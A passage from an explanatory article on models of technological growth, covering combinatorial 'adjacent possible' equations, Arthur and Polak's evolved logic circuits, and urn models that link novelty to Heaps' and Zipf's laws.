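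The counts roughly followed a power law with a slope of −1.198, so items with ten times as many descendants were about 16 times rarer. The fit was good (R² = 0.93), but it excluded descendant counts shared by fewer than five items, which removes much of the information about the most fertile inventions. The slope also changed with α and the cap on combination size.

Researchers can test this pattern without counting every tool in existence, because patents cite the earlier patents they build on. Steel and colleagues left that comparison for future work, and ProSocial World reports the result. The physicist Sergi Valverde traced the descendants of several million US patents filed between 1835 and 2010 and found a slope of 1.30 (dropping the minus sign), while simulations with various parameter values gave slopes from 1.10 to 1.35. The match is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because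 the parameters were free to vary and the patent slope lies near the top of the simulated range. A stricter test would first estimate the success rates from other data and then predict the slope.

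## Which assumptions produce the explosion, and what removes it

The deterministic equation and the random model share five assumptions. Any set of existing items might produce something new. The success rate for sets of a given size stays the same as the stock of items grows. Trying combinations takes no time or resources, so people keep up with them no matter how fast they multiply. Every success adds a new kind of item. All items combine equally readily, regardless of age.

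The explosion hardly depends on treating every set as a candidate, although that assumption sounds the least plausible. Steel and colleagues showed that a fixed success rate for pairs is enough to produce it, so we can ignore larger sets while testing the other assumptions.

### How the success rate changes with variety

When only pairs combine, in continuous time and without losses, a large stock grows as

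dM/dt = α × M² ÷ 2

Now suppose that the success rate falls as variety rises, so that α = c ÷ M^s, where c is a constant and s says how steep the fall is. The equation becomes

dM/dt = (c ÷ 2) × M^(2 − s)

If s = 0, the success rate is fixed and growth is hyperbolic. If s = 1, one factor of M cancels and growth is exponential. If s = 2, both factors cancel and the stock gains the same number of items every year. In the table, every case starts with 100 items and a success rate of one pair in 500 per year, which adds about ten items in the first year.

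| Success rate | Pairs that succeed per year at 10,000 items | New items per year at 10,000 items | Blow-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 1 in 500 | 100,000 | year 10 |
| Falls as 1/√M | 1 in 5,000 | 10,000 | year 20 |
| Falls as 1/M | 1 in 50,000 | 1,000 | never |
| Falls as 1/M² | 1 in 5 million | 10 | never |

With these starting values, the blow-up comes in year 10 ÷ (1 − s) whenever s is below 1. If s is 0.9, that is year 100. At s = 1 there is no blow-up, and the explosion test for random growth gives the same boundary.

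With a fixed success rate, the average item's number of useful partners grows in proportion to the stock. If a hinge combines usefully with one object in a hundred, it has one partner in a stock of 100 and 10,000 in a stock of a million. If the rate falls as 1/M, where M is the size of the stock, the average item has the same number of useful partners however large the stock becomes.

The success rate has to fall faster for larger sets. The number of triples grows as M³, so their success rate has to fall at least as fast as 1/M² to prevent a blow-up. If sets of every size share one success rate, that rate has to fall by almost half with each new item.

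Whether combination leads to explosive growth therefore depends on how quickly the success rate falls as variety rises. A limit on testing is enough to make the success rate fall. The workshop with 1,000 trials a year tests a share of pairs that falls as 1/M², even if later pairs are as promising as earlier ones. Economists have built growth models around such limits.

### What firms, records and patents suggest

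Taalbi (2022) points out in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* that a fixed success rate can concentrate almost all innovation in one firm. This happens if a firm's possible combinations grow faster than its stock of past innovations and it innovates in proportion to those combinations, because any lead then keeps growing.

Taalbi looked for this pattern in new products from the Swedish engineering industry between 1908 and 2016 and did not find it. Organisations innovated at a rate proportional to the number of innovations they had already made. If that proportion stays constant, growth is exponential, as in the 1/M row of the table. Taalbi's explanation is that firms combine only a few kinds of knowledge at a time and search only part of what they know, because testing and absorbing new knowledge is costly. In this account, a shortage of possible combinations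 limits innovation at first, and a shortage of resources limits it later.

This is good evidence against a fixed success rate within a firm, but weaker evidence about a whole economy. Firms also combine things that other firms invented, so the national stock of innovations could grow faster than we would expect from each firm's own record. But Taalbi's totals include improvements to existing products. The share of entirely new product types fell as organisations accumulated innovations, so the number of product types grew more slowly than the totals.

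If every attempt had the same chance of beating the current best, the number of records would rise in proportion to the number of attempts. If attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the hundredth attempt would have a one in a hundred chance of setting a record, and the total would rise as the logarithm of the number of attempts. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds that nine different systems fall between these two cases. The chance of success per attempt therefore falls as attempts accumulate, but more slowly than it would with independent draws. This result cannot supply a value of s for the TAP equation, because a new record is not a new component.

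Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, estimated the exponent 2 − s directly from the number of US patents. They found about 1 during the industrial revolution, about 0.5 from then until late in the twentieth century, and about 2 after 1980 (although a figure caption in the preprint gives 1.5). Taken literally, these estimates mean that growth was exponential, then slower than exponential, then fast enough to approach a blow-up, which they dated to 2027. They also warned that patent-office policy had caused some of the rapid changes in the series, and they dropped the estimates from the version published two years later. At most, the estimates suggest that the exponent changes from one period to another, which makes it risky to extrapolate from any one period.

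### Making the same thing twice

Cortês and colleagues correct the TAP equation for repeated discoveries in the case where every combination succeeds. At each step, the corrected total is the starting stock plus one item for each combination of two or more items in the current stock. Starting from two items, the sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17. The uncorrected equation reaches about 10^38 after the same four steps.

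The correction matters little because old combinations quickly become a tiny minority. Six items form 57 combinations, only four of which were available one step earlier. Fifty-nine items form nearly 6 × 10^17 combinations, only 57 of which are old.

Cortês and colleagues see no simple way to make the same correction when α is below 1, because it would require tracking which combinations had already succeeded. This is easier in the random model. If each combination can succeed only once, and each success gives a different item, a stock that has grown from M₀ to M has used up exactly M − M₀ combinations. With two starting items, α = 0.01 and no losses, subtracting the used combinations lengthens the mean time to explosion from 141 steps to 152.

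How a model treats failed combinations matters more than how it treats repeats. In all these versions, a combination that fails gets another chance at the next step, which is reasonable if people have not yet tried it or found a use for it. But the result changes if only one pair in a hundred can ever work, larger sets never do, and people try every pair as soon as it becomes available. Ten items then form 45 pairs, which yield about half an item on average, and the stock stops growing at about 10.5. Likewise, a stock of 50 stops at about 90, while a stock of 51 eventually explodes. A small stock no longer grows slowly for thousands of steps before exploding. A very long plateau before an explosion therefore requires people to try combinations slowly, or failed combinations to become workable later.

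### A world made of strings

The computer model in *Super-Exponential Growth in Models of a Binary String World* (Villani and Serra, 2023) adds a product to its stock only if that product has never appeared before. Its items are strings of the letters A and B. Two strings can join end to end, so that A and BB make ABB, or one string can break into two. No product has more than two parents. The simulation starts with all 14 strings of up to three letters and carries out one randomly chosen reaction at a time.

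The matching equation, without the check for novelty, is

dx/dt = P × (2α₁x + α₂x²)

where x is the number of kinds of string, P sets the overall speed, and α₁ and α₂ are the rates for breaking and joining. Each break gives two strings, hence the factor of two. The number of possible joins is x² because order matters and a string can join a copy of itself. This equation blows up at a finite date. Villani and Serra found that it fitted the whole simulated curve well, whereas any single exponential curve fitted only part of it.

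They also offer a much weaker test for telling the two kinds of growth apart. They calculate y = x ÷ (2α₁ + α₂x), which they expect to level off if x grows exponentially and to rise without limit if x is heading for a blow-up. In their simulation, y does not level off. But y can never exceed 1 ÷ α₂, however x grows. With the values they use for the test (α₁ = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.9096), y is within 0.02% of that limit once there are 14 strings, so the test can barely distinguish the two kinds of growth.

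Checking for novelty does not stop the acceleration, because joining strings makes longer ones, and each extra letter doubles the number of possible strings. Unmade strings therefore never run short. The 14 starting strings can be joined in 196 ordered pairs, and only 20 of these give a string that already exists. Breaking the starting strings gives nothing new.

This also limits what we can learn about technology from the model. The simulation tests whether rediscovery removes the explosion, but because it counts every string as a success, it leaves out the possibility that most new combinations are useless and won't be used again.

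Villani and Serra tried two variations. In one, strings that reactions had produced more often were more likely to react again. The same number of reactions then produced fewer new kinds of string, but the growth curve kept its shape, even when they made joining a hundred times less likely relative to breaking. In the other, reactions used up their ingredients, and the number of kinds levelled off. That case suits chemistry better than technology, because a reaction consumes its molecules but building a cart doesn't use up the design of the wheel.

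### When old inventions stop combining

Some new items can't be used as components. If only one in ten can, the number of usable items grows at a tenth of the rate, but still in proportion to its own square. The blow-up then comes ten times later but is otherwise unchanged.

Ageing can have a stronger effect. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) give each invention a weight that shrinks with age, measured by the number of inventions that have come after it. We can call the sum of these weights the usable stock. If each new invention needs k components, the rate of invention is proportional to the usable stock raised to the power k.

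In one version, the weight falls as a power of age, age^(−γ). The usable stock then grows as M^(1 − γ) and the rate of invention as M^(k(1 − γ)), for γ below 1. The model blows up if this exponent is above 1, or equivalently if

k > 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

When inventions combine two components, the boundary is at γ = 0.5. At this value, a million inventions give a usable stock of about 2,000, and quadrupling the total only doubles the usable stock. The average success rate over all pairs therefore falls as 1/M, so this is the same boundary as before. When inventions need three components, their number explodes for any γ below two thirds.

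In the other version, the weight falls exponentially with age. Old inventions drop out almost completely, and the usable stock cannot exceed 1 ÷ γ, so the rate of invention eventually becomes constant for any k. Solé and colleagues compare the obsolete inventions to a black hole from which no information escapes. The obsolete stock and the total stock eventually grow at the same rate, so the usable stock between them stays constant.

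Their example starts with 5,000 inventions, combines them in pairs and sets γ at two in a million, so the usable stock cannot exceed 500,000. The next table, calculated from their equation, shows the result with and without ageing.

| Step | Inventions without ageing | Inventions with ageing | New inventions per step with ageing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 200 | 25,000 | 23,000 | 410 |
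| 240 | 125,000 | 74,000 | 3,800 |
| 250 | infinite | 144,000 | 12,500 |
| 270 | – | 1,970,000 | 192,000 |
| 300 | – | 7,950,000 | 200,000 |

Ageing removes the singularity, but the number of inventions still rises about 27-fold between steps 240 and 270. The rate of invention ends up 10,000 times higher than at the start. A model without a singularity can therefore still have a sudden takeoff.

Whether ageing prevents the explosion also depends on how age is measured. If inventions aged by the calendar, a fixed share of the usable stock would drop out each year, like the losses in the TAP equation, and a large enough stock would still explode. Exponential ageing prevents the explosion only because a burst of invention makes older inventions obsolete faster. That assumption seems right for smartphones, which newer models displace, but less so for screws, which engineers still combine with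 new things after centuries of invention.

Solé and colleagues also added inventions that develop from a single predecessor. These produce exponential growth for roughly the first 50 steps, after which inventions that combine two predecessors dominate. With strong ageing, growth then becomes linear. With weak ageing, it looks almost like a blow-up over the simulated period, although the limit on the usable stock must eventually make it linear too.

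### Scarce inventors

None of these changes accounts for the effort of trying combinations. Cortês and colleagues propose a logistic version of the TAP equation to do this, but leave it to future work. In population biology, the logistic equation slows growth to account for parents competing for resources, most simply by subtracting a multiple of M². In the TAP equation, the scarce resource would be inventors, who can think up and test only so many things.

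Copying the biological limiting term unchanged would not be enough to prevent the explosion. That term is a multiple of M², while the number of triples grows as M³ and the number of all combinations as 2^M, so both eventually outgrow it. The limiting term has to grow at least as fast as the number of combinations.

Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, has since built a logistic equation with combinations in it:

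dx/dt = a × x × (1 − x) × [(1 + αx)^n − 1]

Here x is variety as a share of the maximum the world can hold, a sets the speed, and the bracketed expression represents combinations, with n limiting their size. Variety stays low for longer than in the ordinary logistic equation, then rises sharply and levels off at its maximum. Growth is fastest above half the maximum, because combinations continue to multiply beyond that point. With α = 0.3 and n = 10, it peaks at about 76% of the maximum. Andrecut mistakenly puts the peak at half the maximum, as in the ordinary equation.

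The levelling off comes entirely from the factor (1 − x), which puts a ceiling on variety by assumption. With a fixed number of inventors, as in the workshop, variety would instead rise in a straight line with no ceiling, as long as later trials were as promising as earlier ones.

Andrecut's second version comes closer to this kind of scarcity. It keeps the ceiling but adds a stock of resources, such as labour or energy, which new items use up and which regrows at a limited speed. When the growth constant for resources is 0.2, variety rises rapidly and stays high. At 0.1, it rises and crashes repeatedly, because each boom exhausts the resources and each crash lets them recover. At 0.075, variety rises briefly and then collapses. Items in these simulations also disappear at 2% per unit of time, so variety falls whenever too few resources are available to replace them.

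## Simulations that evolve complex logic circuits from simple ones

The models described so far give each combination a chance of yielding something new, regardless of what the new thing does. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) built a model that tests each invention. The inventions are logic circuits, because a computer can work out exactly what any circuit does.

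A logic circuit turns inputs of 0 or 1 into outputs of 0 or 1. Its truth table lists the outputs for every possible set of inputs. Arthur and Polak's simulation starts with a single component, the NAND gate (short for "not and"), which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The table compares it with three other common functions.

| Inputs | NAND | AND | OR | XOR (exclusive or) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
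| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic function, as *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) points out. Sending the same signal to both inputs of a NAND gate reverses it, which gives NOT. A NAND followed by a NOT gives AND, and a NAND whose inputs have each passed through a NOT gives OR. Larger circuits of these gates can compare or add numbers.

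### How the program invents

Arthur and Polak gave the program a fixed list of 87 target functions, which represent the needs of a society. The list includes NOT, versions of AND, OR and XOR with up to 15 inputs, and circuits that compare or add binary numbers of up to eight bits.

At each step, the program picks up to 12 components at random and wires them together at random, without loops. A component can be a NAND gate, a constant 0 or 1, or a circuit that the program stored earlier. The program then compares the new circuit with every goal on the list. It stores the circuit if it comes closer to some goal than any existing circuit, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit with fewer components. If the circuit meets neither condition, the program tries other combinations until one does or it reaches a limit on trials.

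The program also keeps circuits that only partly work. One run produced a circuit, labelled TECH-712, that added 2-bit numbers but got the lowest digit of the answer wrong. The program later combined it with a few more parts to make a correct 2-bit adder.

### From one gate to an adder

The basic version ran for 250,000 steps, which Arthur writes in *The Nature of Technology* took about 20 hours. Its most complex circuits could add two 4-bit numbers, check whether two 4-bit numbers were equal, or compute AND, OR or XOR for eight inputs. Not every run produced all of these circuits, and some took more than 675,000 steps to produce a 4-bit adder.

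Arthur and Polak then cut the list to 13 goals they considered useful for addition. With this shorter list, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. In his book and in a 2016 lecture, *Technology and Combinatorial Evolution*, Arthur counts the 8-bit adder among the results of 250,000 steps without mentioning the shorter list. This makes the basic version look more powerful than it does in the original paper.

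The shorter list works well because addition repeats the same operation. When we add two numbers by hand, we go column by column and carry a digit when necessary. A circuit called a full adder handles one column. It adds a digit from each number to the carried digit, and outputs one digit of the answer and a new carry. Once the program has a 3-bit adder and a full adder, it can make a 4-bit adder by connecting the two correctly. One evolved 4-bit adder was built this way, but also contained a second 3-bit adder that did nothing. Smaller circuits usually replaced such wasteful designs.

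When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the shorter list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. With the full adder on the list, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder before the full adder itself. Having the full adder as a goal must therefore have helped partly by making the program store unfinished attempts at it, which were also useful parts for the 2-bit adder.

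The program's failure to find a 2-bit adder is striking because the circuit was probably only one step away. Three 1-bit adders and an OR circuit are enough to make one, and both types of circuit were still on the list of goals. The program probably found these simple circuits, which would put the 2-bit adder in the adjacent possible, but random wiring never produced it. Arthur and Polak call the circuits around the existing stock the "adjacent probable", which suits a random search better than "adjacent possible" because the search may almost never reach some circuits that are one step away.

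The goals also had to follow a pattern. When Arthur and Polak used random truth tables as final goals, the program often could not reach them from the usual intermediate circuits. Random truth tables also worked less well as intermediate goals, presumably because a circuit that computes an arbitrary function is rarely useful as a part of other circuits.

### Why blind search would fail

A circuit with 16 inputs, enough for two 8-bit numbers, has 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets of inputs. An 8-bit adder has nine outputs, so each set of inputs has 2^9 = 512 possible answers. There are therefore 512^65,536 different functions, or more than 10^177,554, and only one of them is 8-bit addition. Arthur and Polak conclude that random combination would have a negligible chance of finding it in 250,000 steps.

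They are right, but the number greatly exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of those functions need circuits far larger than a few dozen gates. Counting wiring plans is fairer. An engineer can build an 8-bit adder from 68 NAND gates, and there are about 10^205 ways to wire 68 gates to 16 inputs and one another without loops. Many of these plans differ only in how we number the gates, but more than 10^100 different circuits remain. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^27.

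Storing useful circuits replaces this hopeless search with a series of much shorter ones. The program never has to wire up 68 gates at once, because each part it picks may already contain many of them.

In *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026) simulated evolution without stored parts. They started with networks that computed NAND and changed one connection at a time until the networks computed AND. Their fitted curve gives about 90 changes for a network of ten gates and about 7,400 for a network of 1,000, although two gates are enough to compute AND. Useful changes take longer to find in a large network because most changes affect connections that have no influence on the output.

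### Bursts without a blow-up

In Arthur and Polak's simulation, progress was slow at first and then came in bursts. Soon after the program found OR, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. In an example from Arthur's book, a full adder appeared after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders followed fairly quickly. Arthur compares these bursts to the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many new animal groups more than 500 million years ago.

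Such a burst looks a little like the end of the plateau in the TAP equation, but it soon stops. In Arthur and Polak's graph, the total number of circuits ever stored stays below 1,000 over more than 100,000 steps.

The limit on trials is enough to rule out a blow-up. The program ends each step as soon as it finds a useful circuit, so the total can grow by at most about one per step. The number of ways to choose 12 components rises from about 10^15 with 100 components to about 2 × 10^27 with 1,000, so the share of combinations that the program tests falls almost to zero, as in the workshop with a fixed number of trials a year.

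The fixed list of goals imposes a second limit. Once the program has met every goal as efficiently as possible, no other combination counts as useful and the library stops growing, whereas the TAP equation has no such limit.

Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, ran a modified version of the original program with 16 goals, half of them adders for numbers of different lengths. In every run with a single searcher, the number of inventions rose quickly, levelled off and rose again. They suggest that each solved goal makes a batch of inventions possible, and that progress slows once the program has found them. They noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so they regard it as open to debate.

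Suyama and Sato also increased the testing capacity by using groups of up to eight searchers, which built circuits separately and shared them after each round. A run stopped when the group had met all 16 goals or after 100,000 rounds.

| Searchers | Runs that met every goal | Median rounds needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | more than 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | more than 100,000 |
| 4 | 11 of 19 | 94,000 |
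| 8 | 20 of 20 | 51,000 |

These figures come from the paper's list of run lengths. In its supplement, the fastest single searcher met all 16 goals in about 30,000 trials, which contradicts the first row. The slowest had not met the eleventh goal after 100,000 trials, so how long a search takes depends heavily on luck.

Suyama and Sato conclude that larger groups invent faster, but not in proportion to their size. They compared each group with a single searcher working two, four or eight times as fast, and the groups produced fewer inventions. It isn't clear why, since useful circuits are so rare that waiting one round to share them should slow a group very little. Doubling the group from four to eight also nearly halved the median run length, which looks better for large groups than this conclusion suggests.

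Suyama and Sato report that their single-searcher results match those of Arthur and Polak. They used the original program, so the match is a useful check on the results but would not reveal a mistake in the code. A separate Python version, um-tech-evolution's *Circuits*, is meant to replicate the original experiment, but there are no results on its project page.

### Waves of obsolescence

The number of circuits in use sometimes falls even as the total number of inventions rises. When the program finds a better version of a circuit, it replaces the old one wherever other circuits use it. It then removes any parts that were used only in the old circuit, then any parts used only in those, and so on.

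These losses come in bursts caused by new inventions, unlike the steady losses in the TAP equation. The order of discovery also matters. In one run, implication (a function that gives 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0) appeared before NOT. The program used it in many other circuits, then gradually replaced it as simpler parts became available.

In 20 runs, Arthur and Polak found that the sizes of these waves roughly followed a power law. They link this to self-organised criticality, the idea that some systems naturally reach a state in which a small disturbance can have effects of any size. The standard example is a sandpile, where adding one grain may move nothing or start a landslide.

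The evidence for this is weak. The sizes range from 1 to at most 100, because the network never contains many circuits, and over such a short range other distributions can look much like a power law. Arthur and Polak acknowledge the short range and call the result suggestive, but in their conclusion they call it a "strong indication", and in his 2016 slides Arthur states the power law without qualification. Even a clear power law would not establish self-organised criticality, since other processes also produce power laws.

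The program also used circuits very unevenly. A few became parts of many others, but most did not. Steel and colleagues found similar unevenness in their random model, which never tests whether anything is useful. Uneven use is therefore weak evidence that the circuit model captures how people select technologies.

### How much the goal list supplied

Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves, though they say it would have been better for simulated agents to generate it. The list contains a good deal of information about how to build an adder, because it names many of the intermediate circuits and the program can measure how close each attempt comes to each of them. The program also favours circuits that meet a goal exactly. If it has stored 20 of these and 200 others, it picks each of the 20 about ten times as often as each of the 200.

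*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. An organism could earn extra time by computing any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal and needs at least five NAND operations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, although the EQU-only populations tried more variants on average.

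No single intermediate function was essential. Lenski and colleagues withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. By contrast, removing the full adder alone stopped Arthur and Polak's program. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it first appeared. Arthur and Polak's program would not have kept such a change, because it stores only improvements.

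Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer to the question of whether complex features can evolve when such stages exist. It is less helpful for predicting technological growth, because we would also need to know how often the intermediate stages of a future invention will be useful.

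Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, showed that parasites can push organisms towards complexity even when harder functions earn no extra reward. A parasite could infect an organism only if both computed the same function, so organisms could escape by switching to functions that few parasites computed. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. The researchers still chose the nine functions that earned resources.

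Changing the goals can help as well. *Facilitated Variation* reports that NAND circuits evolving towards a fixed goal do not develop separate modules, even when the goal divides neatly into parts. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) report in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that modules can emerge if the goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems, and that evolution can then be much faster. Someone still has to choose such goals, unless the environment happens to provide them.

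Intermediate goals are not always necessary, however. In *Adder*, Korhonen and Kasmire (2012) replaced circuits with numbers. Their program starts with 1, builds other numbers by addition and subtraction, and looks for a set of targets. They can also ban some numbers to represent technologies that do not work. With almost no banned numbers, the program still progressed to large targets without small ones as intermediate goals. Intermediate goals matter more when most combinations fail, as they do with logic circuits.

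Korhonen and Kasmire also object that random search is a poor model of human inventors, so they simulated inventors who aim at a target. These inventors could see only targets next to those they had already reached. With perfect knowledge of their parts and targets, they soon got stuck at banned numbers. Inventors who started with uncertain knowledge made mistakes, some of which carried them past the obstacles. Korhonen and Kasmire call the results preliminary and show only five runs for each case. When the inventors could see every target from the start, they reached all of them quickly.

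Real inventors can often see a distant goal and work backwards from it. Arthur's 2016 lecture describes how Gary Starkweather, working on the laser printer in 1972, wanted to paint an image on a copier drum with a laser. He had to find ways to modulate the beam, move it with a mirror and correct for the mirror's imperfect alignment, but he did not need anyone else to want these solutions first. Arthur suggests, based on the simulation, that radar might not have developed without a need for radio communication. That may be true, but the simulation is weak evidence for it because its program cannot break a distant goal into smaller ones.

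In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2026) let the goals evolve too. They argue that earlier models make endless growth too easy because they assume a society can improve only by adding things, never by simplifying what it has. In their model, one string of 0s and 1s represents a society's culture, including its technology, and another represents its needs. The society gains resources when the strings match and loses them when they don't. It uses its resources to make further changes to both strings.

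In a preprint of the same work, *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (2025), about 98% of simulated societies ran out of resources. This figure covers every combination of settings in the study, so it does not estimate the odds for a real society. Even with the settings that gave the most survivors, only about 11% lasted 10,000 generations. In some runs growth accelerated, because longer strings can bring in more resources, which allow more changes. But resources cannot exceed the length of the needs string, and each change adds at most one digit. If the number of changes is proportional to resources, even the most successful society can grow no faster than exponentially.

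## Urn models in which one novelty opens the way to others

Another family of models describes only the order in which people encounter new things, not how they make them. These models represent discovery as a series of draws from an urn of coloured balls. A draw can stand for a word in a book, a song on a playlist or an invention, and a colour drawn for the first time is a novelty.

### From Pólya's urn to triggering

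The mathematician George Pólya described the basic urn model in 1930. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with a few extra balls of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to come up again, so colours that get ahead early tend to stay ahead. No new colour enters the urn, so novelties stop once every colour has come up.

In 1984 the mathematician Fred Hoppe used a variant of the urn model to describe how mutation adds new versions of a gene. His urn contains a black ball, and whoever draws it puts it back with a ball of a new colour. If every ball is equally likely to be drawn, the black ball's chance falls to one in a thousand by the thousandth draw. The average number of colours is about 7.5 after 1,000 draws and only about 14 after a million. The growth is logarithmic because adding a new colour does not make further new colours more likely.

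*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) added triggering to the urn model, so that one novelty can lead to others. Each drawn ball goes back with ρ extra copies of itself. If its colour has never been drawn before, ν + 1 balls of new colours go in as well. The colours in the urn that have not yet been drawn represent the adjacent possible.

The table shows four draws with ρ = 2 and ν = 1, starting from one red and one blue ball.

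| Draw | Colour | Urn afterwards | Chance that the next colour is new |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| – | – | 1 red, 1 blue | 2 in 2 |
| 1 | red (new) | 3 red, 1 each of blue, green, yellow | 3 in 6 |
| 2 | red | 5 red, 1 each of blue, green, yellow | 3 in 8 |
| 3 | green (new) | 5 red, 3 green, 1 each of blue, yellow, purple, orange | 4 in 12 |
| 4 | purple (new) | 5 red, 3 green, 3 purple, 1 each of blue, yellow, orange, pink, white | 5 in 16 |

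Purple could be drawn fourth only because green had been drawn third. The second draw added only red balls, which made a novelty less likely.

### How quickly new colours appear

Suppose the urn starts with N₀ balls and that D different colours have come up in t draws. Each novelty adds ν + 1 unseen colours and uses up one, so the urn holds N₀ + νD unseen balls. It holds N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls in all. The chance of a novelty is the first number divided by the second. After many draws N₀ no longer matters, and D grows at the rate

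dD/dt = νD ÷ [(ν + 1)D + ρt]

If ν is smaller than ρ, copies of familiar colours come to dominate the urn. The term ρt then outweighs the other term in the brackets, so dD/dt ≈ (ν/ρ) × D/t. A 1% increase in draws brings a ν/ρ per cent increase in colours, so D grows as t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 1 and ρ = 2, D grows as the square root of t, so doubling the number of colours takes four times as many draws.

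If ν is larger than ρ, a fixed share of draws gives new colours. Putting D = ct into the equation gives this share as c = (ν − ρ) ÷ (ν + 1). With ν = 3 and ρ = 1, half of all draws give new colours.

If the two are equal, D grows almost linearly, as t ÷ ln t. The share of draws that give a new colour falls so slowly that it roughly halves between the millionth draw and the trillionth.

### Heaps' law and Zipf's law

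Growth of D as t^β, with β below 1, is known as Heaps' law. It describes how a reader meets fewer new words in each successive chapter of a book. Zipf's law relates an item's frequency to its rank. The frequency of the Rth most common word in a text is roughly proportional to R^(−α). When α is 1, the tenth most common word occurs half as often as the fifth.

Both laws follow from the urn when ν is smaller than ρ. Each colour's share of the draws tends to stay constant after its early draws, so a colour that first came up at draw 100 will have come up about t ÷ 100 times by draw t. Colours ranked by frequency are therefore roughly in order of discovery. By Heaps' law, the colour at rank R first came up at a draw proportional to R^(ρ/ν), so its frequency falls as R^(−ρ/ν). The Zipf exponent, α = ρ/ν, is therefore the reciprocal of the Heaps exponent, β = ν/ρ.

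An older model by Udny Yule and Herbert Simon adds a new word with the same probability at every step. It produces Zipf's law, but the number of different words always grows linearly. The urn model also produces linear growth when ν is larger than ρ.

However, finding both laws in a set of data does not establish that novelties trigger one another, because both laws can arise without triggering. In the supplement to a 2013 preprint of their paper, Tria and colleagues note that picking words at random from a fixed list whose frequencies follow Zipf's law also produces Heaps' law, with the same relation between the exponents.

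### Books, songs, Wikipedia and tags

Tria and colleagues tested the model on records of four activities: words in Project Gutenberg books, plays on the music site Last.fm, edits of English Wikipedia, and tags that users of the bookmarking site Delicious gave to web pages. The last column, calculated from their exponents, shows how much longer a record must become for its number of different items to double.

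| Items | Size of the record | Heaps exponent | Lengthening needed to double the items |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Words | 4,600 texts, 280 million words | 0.45 | 4.7 times |
| Artists | 1,000 listeners, 19 million plays | 0.56 | 3.4 times |
| Songs | the same | 0.68 | 2.8 times |
| Wikipedia pages | edits up to March 2012 | 0.77 | 2.5 times |
| Tags | 650,000 users, 140 million tags | 0.78 | 2.4 times |

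The urn can match any of these exponents because ν/ρ can take any value. The prediction that α = 1/β is a stricter test, and the data fit it only for rarer items, while common words follow a flatter curve.

The relation doesn't hold in single books. *Moby-Dick* has a Zipf exponent of 1.22, which would imply a Heaps exponent of 0.82, but the measured value is 0.60. Tria and colleagues explain that one novel is too short to show how the rarest words behave. Pooling records can also change the exponent. The number of different pages that an individual Wikipedia editor has worked on grows roughly linearly, while the exponent for all editors together is 0.77. The researchers joined the books in random order, so the pooled book record isn't chronological.

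These tests also use a looser idea of the adjacent possible than Kauffman's, because it includes things that already exist, such as a song that is new to a listener. Tria and colleagues call anything new to a particular person a novelty and anything new to the world an innovation. Because the same statistical patterns appear in both, they suggest that the two may share dynamics. The similarity is only a hint, though, and learning which songs people have yet to hear may tell us little about how quickly anyone can invent a better battery.

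### Do related novelties cluster?

If one novelty leads to another, related novelties should arrive close together. Tria and colleagues grouped songs by artist, and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. They divided the record from a group's first appearance onwards into as many equal stretches as the group had entries. They used entropy to measure how evenly the entries were spread, with 1 meaning that every stretch contains one entry and 0 that a single stretch contains them all.

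Entropy was lower in the real records than in shuffled copies, and entries from the same group more often followed one another closely. For songs and Wikipedia pages, the researchers counted only the first time each user played a song or edited a page, so the clusters do not come from repeated plays or edits by the same user.

This is better evidence for triggering than the two power laws, but it has weaknesses. For individual listeners, entropy dipped at about ten songs per artist, and the researchers suspect that people were playing whole albums. If so, one new song led to another only because the album kept playing. The researchers also had no good way to group words or tags by meaning, so they treated each one as its own group. Their test on books therefore shows that writers use the same word in bursts, but not that one new word leads to a different one.

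The basic urn cannot produce clusters, because the colour of the last ball drawn has no direct influence on the next draw. Tria and colleagues therefore built a second version in which balls unrelated to the last one are weighted by a factor η less than 1. In a simulation with ν = 10, ρ = 8 and η = 0.3, novelties clustered much as they do in the data. The estimated Heaps exponent was 0.375, whereas the basic urn would give linear growth with the same ν and ρ. Favouring balls related to the last one therefore makes novelties cluster but slows the overall rate at which they appear.

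### When the rules change along the way

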